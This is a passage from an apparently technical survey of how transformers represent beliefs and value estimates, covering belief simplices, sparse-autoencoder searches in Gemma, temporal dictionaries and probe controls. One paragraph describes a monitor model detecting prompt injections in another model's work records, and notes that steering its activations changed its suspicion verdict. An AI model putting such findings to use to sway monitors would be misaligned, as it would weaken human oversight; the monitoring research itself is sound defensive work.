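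Piotrowski and colleagues found this computation in trained networks. The attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which symbols were in the sequence, and the value vectors pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal that matched the sum and differed visibly from the exact beliefs. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the geometry of the exact beliefs. The match with the sum was good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

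The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, because the process changes state so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. The corrections must therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. In these cases, networks learned a distorted triangle with one head and the correct triangle with two, which pushed in opposite directions.

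These networks compute a new belief at every symbol without revising the previous one. The attention layer's only inputs are the symbols and their positions, so the belief at one symbol doesn't influence the belief at the next. The output of a transformer's last layer isn't an input at later symbols either, so the network also computes anew each of the beliefs that form the triangle Shai and colleagues found there.

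Deeper networks can compute beliefs in other ways. The exact belief after many symbols comes from multiplying the symbols' tables together and rescaling at the end, and the multiplications can be grouped in any way. Multiplying neighbouring tables in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, combines 16 symbols in four rounds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of binary tree to show that a transformer can approximate the whole chain of updates with a depth that grows only logarithmically with sequence length.

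*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that the uncertainty of a small transformer's predictions followed that of an exact Bayesian observer symbol by symbol, and stayed close on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training. This shows that the network handles new evidence well, but it could do so with a step-by-step update, a tree or a corrected sum.

### Searching Gemma for belief triangles

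Researchers don't have exact beliefs to use in a regression for a large language model, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the geometric shapes that beliefs would form. Beliefs about three possible causes, for example, would lie in a triangle. A dictionary can split such a shape among many features, so Levinson looked for groups of features that together span one.

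The search used a published SAE with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Levinson first grouped decoder directions that lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. This is like ordinary clustering, except that each cluster is centred on a subspace instead of a point. Levinson did this twice, once with 512 groups and once with 768.

For each group, Levinson ran web text through the model and rebuilt the part of each activation that came from the group's features. A small autoencoder called AANet then learned to describe each of these vectors as a mixture of K extreme points, the corners of a simplex. The mixture weights are the vector's barycentric coordinates, and if the simplex represents a belief, they should be the belief's probabilities. Levinson tried two to seven corners and looked for the number after which adding more helped little. Levinson excluded groups with two corners,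 because a line between two points is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes at once. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were processes from quantum theory whose states lie on a sphere. Each token combined one symbol from each process, so the vocabulary had 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 tokens. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Each of the five processes matched a different cluster of features. Linear regression from the clusters to the true hidden beliefs gave R² values between 0.31 and 0.89 on new data, with a mean of 0.61.

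The method found the groups without using the true beliefs, and correctly gave the Mess3 clusters three corners. But the mean of 0.61 comes from the best of many settings for the SAE and the clustering, and Levinson could identify the best one only because the true beliefs were known. Settings for Gemma can't be chosen this way because its true beliefs are unknown.

In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate clusters, each with 4 to 26 features. Eleven had three corners and two had four. A language model proposed labels for the corners, most of them grammatical or stylistic, such as first, second and third person. As a control, Levinson divided the features into random groups and screened them the same way. Three of the random groups passed.

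### Is the mixture more than its parts?

A group of features can span a triangle without encoding a belief. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, in which each feature covers its own region of the triangle and nothing in the model represents a mixture. Levinson's main test was whether the full set of mixture weights predicts Gemma's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the cluster. For 50 tokens whose probability varied a lot, Levinson fitted one linear model that predicts the probabilities from the mixture weights and one that predicts them from each feature. Levinson compared the models separately for activations near the corners of the triangle and for those in its interior.

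Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one of these sets:

| Cluster | Features | Proposed distinction | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Type of word | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | Complexity of syntax | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | Person and complexity | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | Syntactic role | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
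| 768_596 | 6 | Grammatical person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

The size of the advantage varied by cluster. In the interior, the mixture weights of cluster 512_504 had a mean R² of 0.441, compared with 0.307 for the best feature. For 512_181, the mean R² was 0.235 for the mixture weights and 0.160 for the best feature. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ show only that the mixture weights did better on all 50 tokens, since the smallest possible value with 50 tokens is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The 50 comparisons were also not independent, because they all used the same stretches of text.

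The test may not rule out tiling for these clusters, although Levinson concludes that it does. For example, three features could each be active in a different kind of text, with no mixtures, while a token's log-probability is −1, −2 or −3 depending on the kind. If the three kinds are equally common, the best single feature explains 75% of the variance, while a set of weights that identifies all three kinds explains all of it. The weights do better because they can separate three categories, which one feature can't do. Interior points are better evidence, as Levinson says, because several corners contribute to them. Even for those points, a linear model with access to all the cluster's features would be a fairer comparison than a single feature.

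The paper's text and the rows of its results table show that no control cluster passed, but the table's caption says that one passed on the interior points. Even if none did, three controls are too few to show that candidates pass more often. If both groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. Two of the controls were also not closely matched to the candidates, since they contained 47 and 51 features, far more than any candidate.

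The second main test was steering. Levinson pushed activations from one corner towards another, had Gemma continue the text, and asked another language model whether the continuation fitted the target corner's label. The judge had to be able to recognise the labels in ordinary text, which ruled out five candidates, including four of the five that had passed the prediction test. The other eight scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the controls between 0.150 and 0.358. Only cluster 768_596 scored higher than the best control. Each score is the best result from several strengths and durations of steering, which tends to raise the scores of candidates and controls alike.

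Cluster 768_596 is the only one with positive results on both tests, but it is doubtful that it forms a triangle. Its corners seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner, even though 78% of the near-corner examples were near it, and Levinson calls it a phantom vertex. Steering worked between the other two corners, with success rates of 67% and 43%. In the interior, the mixture did worse than the best single feature. The cluster therefore mainly shows a contrast between two kinds of text, which is close to the two-corner case that the search excluded.

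### From a shape to a revision

Shuffling the tokens in Levinson's data would not change the triangles. It would not change the prediction test either, because that test compares mixture weights with next-token probabilities at the same position. But a belief has to change in a particular way from one token to the next. In the Mess3 example, a point at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) must move to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) after a B. A cluster that classifies the current sentence by its pronouns could fill the same triangle and jump between corners regardless of where it was before.

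*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied small transformers trained on HMMs with four hidden states. The study grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster with a hidden state, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. It measured how far these frequencies were from the true transition probabilities, with 0 as a perfect match. The task had three versions, which differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state.

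| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters | SAE on trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.117 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.416 |

When the symbols are clear, an untrained network produces nearly the same transitions as the trained one, because random weights pass on enough information about recent symbols. Training made a reliable difference only in the middle version. A probe could read the exact beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, and usually better from a list of the last four symbols. Encoding the activations with an SAE before clustering didn't help, although this was a single small SAE with little training.

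These results show that a plausible sequence of states can be misleading, but they don't test the belief update directly. Even in the clearest version, an exact observer's best guess is the true state only 56% of the time, so its guesses wouldn't follow the true transition probabilities exactly either. A direct test would take the network's whole belief, apply the update formula after each symbol, and compare the result with the network's next belief.

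*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closer to this by using text that resembles ordinary English. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at each token. The active direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew the transition rule and Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, Jerpelea could calculate the exact belief about the active direction. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone.

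A probe on the new transformer predicted the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, a probe on a control transformer reached 0.41. The control had learned from similar text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so most of the fit doesn't depend on having learned the ring. The control also had to learn that directions persist, so its 0.41 could still involve a kind of updating. The difference of 0.08 is more telling because it arose only after the first change of direction in a document, as the update formula predicts. Before that change, when learning the ring gives no advantage, the probes did equally well on both transformers.

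The same study shows that shapes in the activations can be misleading. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring, but much of it came from the text just before each change. Activations still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, so neighbouring averages were pulled together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the main two-dimensional plot. A weaker ring remained, and it matched the true order better than any of the 2,519 alternative orders. Jerpelea didn't intervene on this ring, so its role in the model's predictions is unknown.

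Such a test would be hard to apply to Levinson's clusters, because nobody knows how a given word should change a belief about, say, grammatical person. Researchers could instead learn the update rule from data. They would predict a cluster's next mixture weights from its current weights and the new token, then check on other texts whether this works better than predicting from recent tokens alone. If the cluster carries a persistent belief, the current weights should help. They would still need to change the weights at one token and look for the expected change at later tokens.

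Levinson calculated mixture weights only for tokens at which at least one feature of the cluster was active. The SAE uses about 68 of its 16,384 features per token, so a cluster of six features with average activity would have weights for at most 2.5% of tokens, and a cluster of 26 for at most 11%. Some features are much more active than average, but a belief measured at only one token in forty can't be followed from word to word. If Gemma keeps such a belief between those tokens, it must do so outside the cluster's features.

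### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Changes in belief are easier to follow in a model's answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) examines how examples in a prompt and changes to the activations combine. The experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each designed to reveal a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The persona would answer yes to half the questions in its set and no to the rest. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the prompt and measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer the next question as the persona would.

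They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector was the average difference between activations for prompts that fit the persona and prompts that don't. On their account, the examples are evidence for the persona, while steering changes the prior, the model's belief before it sees any evidence. In log-odds, these two influences add up:

log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

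Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, b is the initial log-odds, and a and γ set the size of each effect. If every example were independent evidence of equal strength, α would be 0 and the log-odds would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work had found slower growth in language models, so the researchers used α to account for the difference.

The formula implies a tipping point at which the persona becomes more likely than not. With a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach it without steering. Steering at m = 1 reduces this to 4, and steering at m = −1 raises it to 36. A small change in steering can therefore cause a large change in behaviour when the prompt is near the tipping point.

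For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones, and its predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers fitted the four parameters separately for each persona and averaged over many prompts, so the formula doesn't predict how the model will respond to a new persona or to one particular example. The examples in the persona prompts also all pointed the same way, so the model never had to lower a belief after contrary evidence, which is where different update rules would differ most.

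The formula also does not show that steering acts on a prior. The same addition would result if the vector made the persona's answer more likely when the model answers, without changing how it interprets the examples. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model carries out the inference, but they found that steering usually works in only one or a few layers, which suggests where to look for features that carry the belief.

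In a later study of beliefs that rise and fall, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a language model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 on emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear. The ratings concern the story as a whole rather than what each character believes. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded before the model saw any question, and adding a vector for one emotion shifted the ratings through the rest of the story. The researchers note that these changes are difficult to model directly as Bayesian updates because the strength of the evidence varies enormously from text to text. For example, when the hero falls into a hole, the happiness rating drops and the sadness rating later rises, but no formula gives how much that sentence should have changed either rating.

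## Dictionaries that take earlier tokens into account

An ordinary SAE's training ignores the order of the tokens, even though a model's representation of a story changes from one sentence to the next. Temporal dictionaries are sparse dictionaries whose training also takes earlier tokens into account. Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part explained by the context and a part that is new. Temporal SAEs' training favors steady activation in some features, and Persistent SAEs let each feature fade at its own rate.

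### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues approximate the activation at token t as a sum of two parts that share a dictionary D:

xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

The predicted code pₜ comes from an attention layer that belongs to the dictionary, not to the language model. The layer encodes every activation, uses the current token's encoding as the query, and takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' encodings. The new code nₜ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever is left:

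nₜ = TopK(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

where TopK keeps the k largest entries. Training minimises

(1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)]

The sparsity penalty R, or the TopK limit that replaces it, applies only to the new code, so the predicted code can be dense.

"Predicted" is a loose name for the predicted part, because the attention layer that computes it uses the current activation as its query. Suppose the outcomes so far in a points game are 5, 5, 5 and 0, and the next is 0. A forecast based on the average would be 3.75 too high. The attention layer can instead use the new 0 to find the earlier 0 and put all its weight there, which leaves almost nothing in the new part. A surprising outcome therefore doesn't have to produce a large new part.

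Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Its squared error was 14% to 15% of the activations' squared length on stories, web text and code, the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. But when Luo and colleagues trained both methods with 16,384 features and a limit of about 20 sparse features per token, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. It did worse even though its attention layer added about a billion parameters.

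The clearest difference from ordinary SAEs is in how the codes relate to the slow and fast parts of the activations, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predicted code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Some of this follows from the design, since a weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. But the predicted code also matches the slow part of the model's activations, which an arbitrary average would not necessarily do. A value estimate that lasts for many tokens should therefore be easier to find in the predicted code than in an ordinary SAE's code.

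However, it might not appear as a single feature. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma, the combined code had more than 3,600 non-zero entries per token, only 20 of them from the sparse new code. Lubana and colleagues found that the predicted codes for a text vary in only about 20 to 30 effective dimensions, so the entries mostly change together. They applied the usual labelling methods only to the new code. A researcher would probably need a probe to read a value from the predicted code, as with raw activations.

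### Recovering a graph from the prompt

The best evidence that the predicted code contains something learned from the prompt comes from the random walk over a 3×3 grid of ordinary words. A two-dimensional projection of Gemma's predicted codes clearly showed the grid, while the new codes and those of ordinary SAEs showed it only partly.

The predicted code is an average over earlier words, and averaging could produce some of this shape, as Arditi showed with random vectors. But Gemma's raw activations already contain the grid, so the averaging may only have sharpened it.

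Lubana and colleagues also tested whether editing the code could change Gemma's predictions. They replaced the final token's position in the projection with that of another node and checked whether the model now predicted that node's neighbours. With the predicted code, this worked for four of the nine nodes. They write in the main text that no other code allowed such edits, but report in an appendix that two of the four nodes also responded to edits of the new code. The successful edits show that the code contains information Gemma uses to choose the next word. That information could be just the identity of the current word, which induction heads can use to look up what followed it earlier.

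A test closer to belief revision used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" looks like a noun until the reader reaches "the boat". The similarities between the predicted codes for the subject, verb and object were nearly the same in 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the code allows for the correct reading, but a code that didn't reflect the ambiguity could give the same result. Evidence of revision would have to appear at "the boat" or later, because later tokens can't change a transformer's activations at "man".

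How much of the same text counts as new also depends on the training run and the layer. The predicted and new codes compete to account for the same activation. Early in training the new code accounts for most of it, and after a chaotic phase the predicted code normally does. In some runs the new code suddenly became dominant again and the predicted code became useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama 3.1 8B until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. The predicted code also lost its dominance in Llama's deep layers, at about the relative depth where Demircan and colleagues lesioned their TD feature for the graph task.

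### The dictionary's error and the model's error

The new part resembles a prediction error because it is the difference between an activation and an estimate of it based on earlier activations. But the researcher's dictionary computes this difference, and the language model itself may not compute or use it. The same subtraction can be done on any sequence of vectors, including the activations of a transformer with random weights.

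The difference can even be exactly proportional to a textbook error. The model that counts rewards of 1, 1 and 0 never computes an error. Suppose its activation after each reward contains just the latest reward and the current mean. These are (1, 0.75) after the second reward and (0, 0.6) after the third. A simple temporal dictionary that predicts no change would give a new part of (−1, −0.15). The second number is exactly a fifth of the textbook error, −0.75, because the learning rate at that step is a fifth.

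The same dictionary would distort an error that the model did compute. If the activation had a third entry for the error, that entry would go from +0.333 after the second reward to −0.75 after the third. The new part would contain the change, −1.083, instead of the error. Temporal Feature Analysis makes its estimate with attention instead of using the last value, so the numbers would differ, but it also subtracts that estimate from the whole activation, including any error in it.

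Lesioning the whole new part wouldn't settle the question either, because it would remove much of the information about the latest reward, which a model needs whether it counts or revises an estimate.

Some language models do compute an error of this general kind, by design. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer used in Qwen3.5 models. The layer keeps a memory matrix S and updates it at each token with a key k, a value v and a step size β. Without the factor that makes old memories fade, the rule is

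Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ = Sₜ₋₁ + βk(vᵀ − kᵀSₜ₋₁)

The memory currently returns kᵀSₜ₋₁ for the key, so the last bracket is an error, which the layer uses to correct the memory. This error concerns stored associations rather than rewards, but the model computes it within its own forward pass.

Young trained a dictionary on these memory matrices, with entries of the same form as the write βkvᵀ, and then replaced single writes with single entries. At 92.4% of the tested positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing the write kept the output closer to the original than deleting it did. The same method did no better than chance in one part of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The entries replace only the write, which contains the new value without the subtraction, so this dictionary doesn't isolate the error even in a model known to use one.

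### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* starts from an assumption about language. Bhalla and colleagues suppose that high-level content, such as the topic, stays constant within a sequence, while low-level content, such as grammar, changes from token to token. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content. These features must reconstruct each activation as well as they can alone, and the full dictionary must then reconstruct it more closely:

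‖x − D_H z_H − c‖² + ‖x − Dz − c‖²

where z_H contains only the high-level features. A contrastive loss then encourages those features to be similar at adjacent tokens of one text and different across texts. For text i in a batch, it is

−log [exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ⁱ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ʲ))]

where z again means the high-level features, s is cosine similarity, and j runs over all the texts in the batch. The full loss averages this over the batch and adds a mirror-image term.

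Suppose a batch has two texts, and a token's high-level features have a similarity of 0.9 to those of the previous token in the same text and 0.1 to those of the previous token in the other text. The loss is then 0.37. If the features change within the text and the first similarity drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.51. Features that never change, even between texts, make both similarities equal to 1 and give a loss of 0.69. The loss is therefore low for features that stay steady within a text but differ between texts.

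The dictionary uses pairs of tokens only in training. Afterwards, its encoder reads one activation at a time and stores nothing from earlier tokens. This is useful for studying learning, because a feature that stays active must reflect something in the model's current activation. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, most of the strongest features switched at the boundaries, but a few stayed active in later texts. They suggest these features stayed active because the model had retained some of the earlier context.

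The constraint reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. In Gemma 2 2B, a Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Its features also made it easier to identify the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. The smoothness score is each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. The high-level features scored 0.10, the low-level ones 0.15, and those of an ordinary SAE 0.13.

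This separation may be fragile. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, they found a similar difference in Gemma but the reverse in Pythia 160M, where the high-level features scored 0.18 and the low-level ones 0.11. Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the low-level ones in the same model.

The main difficulty in using these dictionaries to study learning from the prompt is their assumption that features stay constant through a text. This may hold for a topic, but a value estimate has to change when the evidence does.

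### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues did not want to decide in advance which features should be slow, so they first measured how long an ordinary SAE feature leaves a trace in later activations. In natural documents, the trace faded roughly in proportion to τ^(−0.32), where τ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. In documents made of unrelated sentences, the exponent was between −0.87 and −0.92. On these fitted curves, the trace after 64 tokens is about 26% of its one-token level in natural documents and 2% to 3% in documents of unrelated sentences.

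Their context-correction experiment, which added earlier feature activations to the SAE's reconstruction of the current token, had a much smaller effect. Activations from the previous token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error in Pythia 160M and about 0.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Activations from 16 tokens earlier removed only about 0.02% in Gemma. The correction let each feature contribute only along its own direction, so it could have missed more complicated dependence on earlier tokens. The reduction in error is far smaller than the persistence curves might suggest, probably because the current activation already contains most of what persists.

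The Persistent SAE gives each feature a state h as well as an activation a:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The encoder computes a from the current token, with about 20 active features per token, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from all the states. Training fits a separate λ for each feature, along with the rest of the dictionary, to reduce the ordinary reconstruction error. The loss does not reward smoothness, so a feature becomes slow only if carrying its state forward helps reconstruction.

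Most features lost their state quickly. In Pythia, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below about 0.44. The slowest labelled example in Gemma, a feature for cosmology, has a λ of 0.918 and loses half its state in about eight tokens. Over an episode of the points game, which takes about 30 tokens, it would keep only 8% of its state. Such a feature could carry a value from one episode to the next only if the model's activations kept reactivating it.

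Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, close to BatchTopK's 94% and 73%. Their slow features tracked topics well. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe scored 0.80 with the slowest 1% of Gemma's features and 0.56 with a random 1%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, averaging over time explains a good part of the overall signal. When the researchers averaged an ordinary SAE's features with λ fixed at 0.9, a probe on the whole dictionary scored 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the whole Persistent SAE, although the averaged features were much worse at reconstruction.

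They also used Gemma 2 2B as an external monitor that read records of another model's work. Some records contained a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in text that the working model retrieves. Up to 350 tokens after the injection, a probe could detect it better from the slow features than from fast features or ordinary SAE features. Steering along a direction built from the slow features also changed Gemma's answer about whether the record was suspicious. The slow features therefore encode something close to a belief about a hidden cause, but the experiment had no correct probability to compare them with. It also tested the monitor, not the model that had received the injection.

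### Does smoothing hide abrupt updates?

A Persistent SAE can make an abrupt revision look gradual. Suppose a model raises a value estimate from 0 to 1 in one step and keeps it there. If a feature with λ = 0.9 represents the estimate, its state is 0.1 at the first token and takes 22 tokens to reach 0.9. An error that lasts one token would appear as a small bump followed by a long tail.

The state can also imitate learning. Its equation is the same as

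hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(aₜ − hₜ₋₁)

which is the rule for a learner that corrects an estimate by a fixed fraction of its error. Every feature's state obeys this rule with a learning rate of 1 − λ, whatever the language model does. Any test of whether successive values follow an update rule should therefore use the activations a, not the states h.

In the published results, most of the accumulation came from the dictionary rather than from the encoder's processing of each token. On a smoothness measure where lower is smoother, the states of the slow features scored 0.05 in Pythia and 0.03 in Gemma. The activations behind them scored 0.21 and 0.26, which is less smooth than an ordinary SAE's activations. In one text that joined four subjects, the average similarity between the states of two tokens was 0.57 higher if they came from the same subject, while the difference for the activations was only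 0.03.

Both designs allow an error signal to change abruptly. Training can give a brief signal a small λ in a Persistent SAE, or place it among the 80% of features that a Temporal SAE leaves unconstrained. Even the constrained, high-level features can change abruptly with only a small penalty. If ten of them are equally active and one is replaced by another, the cosine similarity is still 0.9. The high-level features could therefore include estimates that jump only occasionally, but they are unlikely to include a feature for errors.

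Averaging over whole passages is riskier. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. They describe the average as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and discards fast ones. Averaging would also cancel errors of opposite sign, as in the reward example, where the three errors (+0.5, +0.333 and −0.75) average only 0.028. Der and colleagues also observe that concept features often activate at scattered tokens instead of varying smoothly, so even a lasting idea may not produce the steady activity that a Temporal SAE rewards.

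Averaging can still help detect that a revision took place somewhere in a passage. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a chain of reasoning abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", an SAE trained on averages over passages found 66% of the cases, while a Temporal SAE and an ordinary SAE each found less than 5%. So training on adjacent tokens did not prevent the Temporal SAE from relying on surface cues. But backtracking is a property of the text, and a feature can respond to a written change of plan even if the model has not revised any internal estimate.

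### Testing temporal dictionaries on a prediction error

None of these studies compares its features with a Q-value, a TD error or an exactly calculated belief. The closest comparisons are with the position in a graph, the presence of an injection and the written change of plan. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies a Temporal SAE to reinforcement learning, but it follows features across weight updates during training rather than across a prompt.

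A direct test could use two small transformers with hand-set weights that estimate the chance of a reward from a sequence of ones and zeros. One would carry its estimate forward in extra tokens, as in the constructions of Anand and colleagues, and write each prediction error to the residual stream. The other would count the rewards through attention without computing a prediction error. Both would give the same estimates. Researchers would train an ordinary SAE and each kind of temporal dictionary on both models, with the same number of active sparse features per token.

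They would then look for features that track the error when the latest reward is held fixed and earlier rewards vary. A good dictionary should have such a feature for the first model but not for the second. If it had equally good ones for both, the dictionary itself would probably be computing the error, either by subtracting activations or by combining the reward with the estimate.

A sudden change in the rewards would test for smoothing. After 20 rewards of 0, the estimate is 0.045, so a reward of 1 produces an error of 0.955, and the estimate then rises to 0.087. The error feature should be strongly active at that token and almost inactive at the next, unless another surprising reward follows. If the activation in a Persistent SAE showed this jump but the state did not, the dictionary would have captured the error and then smoothed it.

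The dictionaries that passed could then be tried on Llama 3 70B in the two-step game, using activations from every token between the points and the next choice. A copy of Llama with random weights would replace the counting model.

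## Probing for value and error as a text unfolds

A researcher who already knows which quantity to look for can train a probe to read it from the activations, whether or not a dictionary has a separate feature for it. Applying the probe at every token gives a curve to compare with the one a learning algorithm predicts. Probing is more sensitive than searching a dictionary, but a probe can also produce a convincing curve for a quantity that the model never computes.

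### From one reading to a curve

The simplest probe is linear. From the activation hₜ at token t, it computes

v̂ₜ = w·hₜ + b

To look for a value estimate in the points game, a researcher would write many records with different rewards and run a learning algorithm on each to get the correct values. The researcher would then fit w and b on some of the records, always at the same kind of token, such as the "pick" before each choice. With w and b fixed, the researcher would compute v̂ at every token of the remaining records. If the model revises a stored estimate, v̂ should stay constant within an episode and change just after the points appear. For a Bayesian learner that sees rewards of 1, 1 and 0, v̂ should go from 0.5 to 0.667, then 0.75, then 0.6. If each new value appears only at the next "pick", the model may be computing it when it has to choose, although it might also store the value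 in another direction until then.

A probe can combine many directions, so it can find a value that a dictionary splits among several features. In the earlier example of a value stored along half a circle, the best of five features had a correlation of 0.57 with the value. A linear probe on the same activations would reach 0.99.

Probes have recovered intermediate results from small regression models, and Bigelow and colleagues used them to follow a model's impressions of a story. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) probes for something closer to a learning variable, in models that have to infer a user's preferences and choose among three flights. In fine-tuned models, probes could read a prior and a posterior belief about the preferences from around layers 15 to 25 onwards. The paper cautions that the probes can't show whether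 the belief affects the model's predictions.

Curves from real models can be very noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be harmful. When a probe read one token at a time, its estimated probability moved by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. These single-token probes had an average AUC of 0.72 across seven models. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that pooled information from all the tokens so far reached 0.91 to 0.93.

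Pooling suits a safety monitor but can distort the study of learning. One method takes a running mean, which changes at each token by

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (hₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t

A running mean of activations follows a learner's update rule whatever the model does, as does the state of a Persistent SAE. At token 500, a new activation moves the mean by 1/500 of the difference between the activation and the previous mean. Max pooling instead keeps the highest value that each entry of the probe's hidden layer has reached. These entries can never fall, so the probe's output can reflect bad news only if the news raises some other entry. A safer way to reduce noise is to average readings at the same token over many records that have the same rewards but different names and wording.

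### Controls for probes

A probe with enough parameters can fit almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each input gets a random label that stays the same wherever the input occurs. If the real task is to name the part of speech of a word, the control might label every "dog" a verb and every "run" an adjective. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

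selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that for part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

A probe can have low selectivity even when it learns little itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little. The control task's labels are random, but they depend on the word, and activations contain plenty of information about which word is present.

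Probing over a long text also needs a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more likely for states from early in the chain, so the paper uses two controls for position. The first gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the points game, the equivalent is to shuffle the correct values among records at the same episode. A probe that relies on slow drift would do as well on the shuffled values as on the real ones.

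Neither control can detect a probe that does simple arithmetic, such as subtracting the model's estimate from the latest reward to get a prediction error. Such a probe would have high selectivity, because random labels are much harder to fit than a subtraction. Multi-layer probes can do more, such as turning counts of rewards and trials into a Bayesian mean even if the model never does the division. One check is to train the same probe on a quantity that is equally easy to compute but useless to a learner, such as the reward plus the estimate. If the probe predicts the sum as accurately as the difference, its success with the difference is not evidence that the model computes an error.

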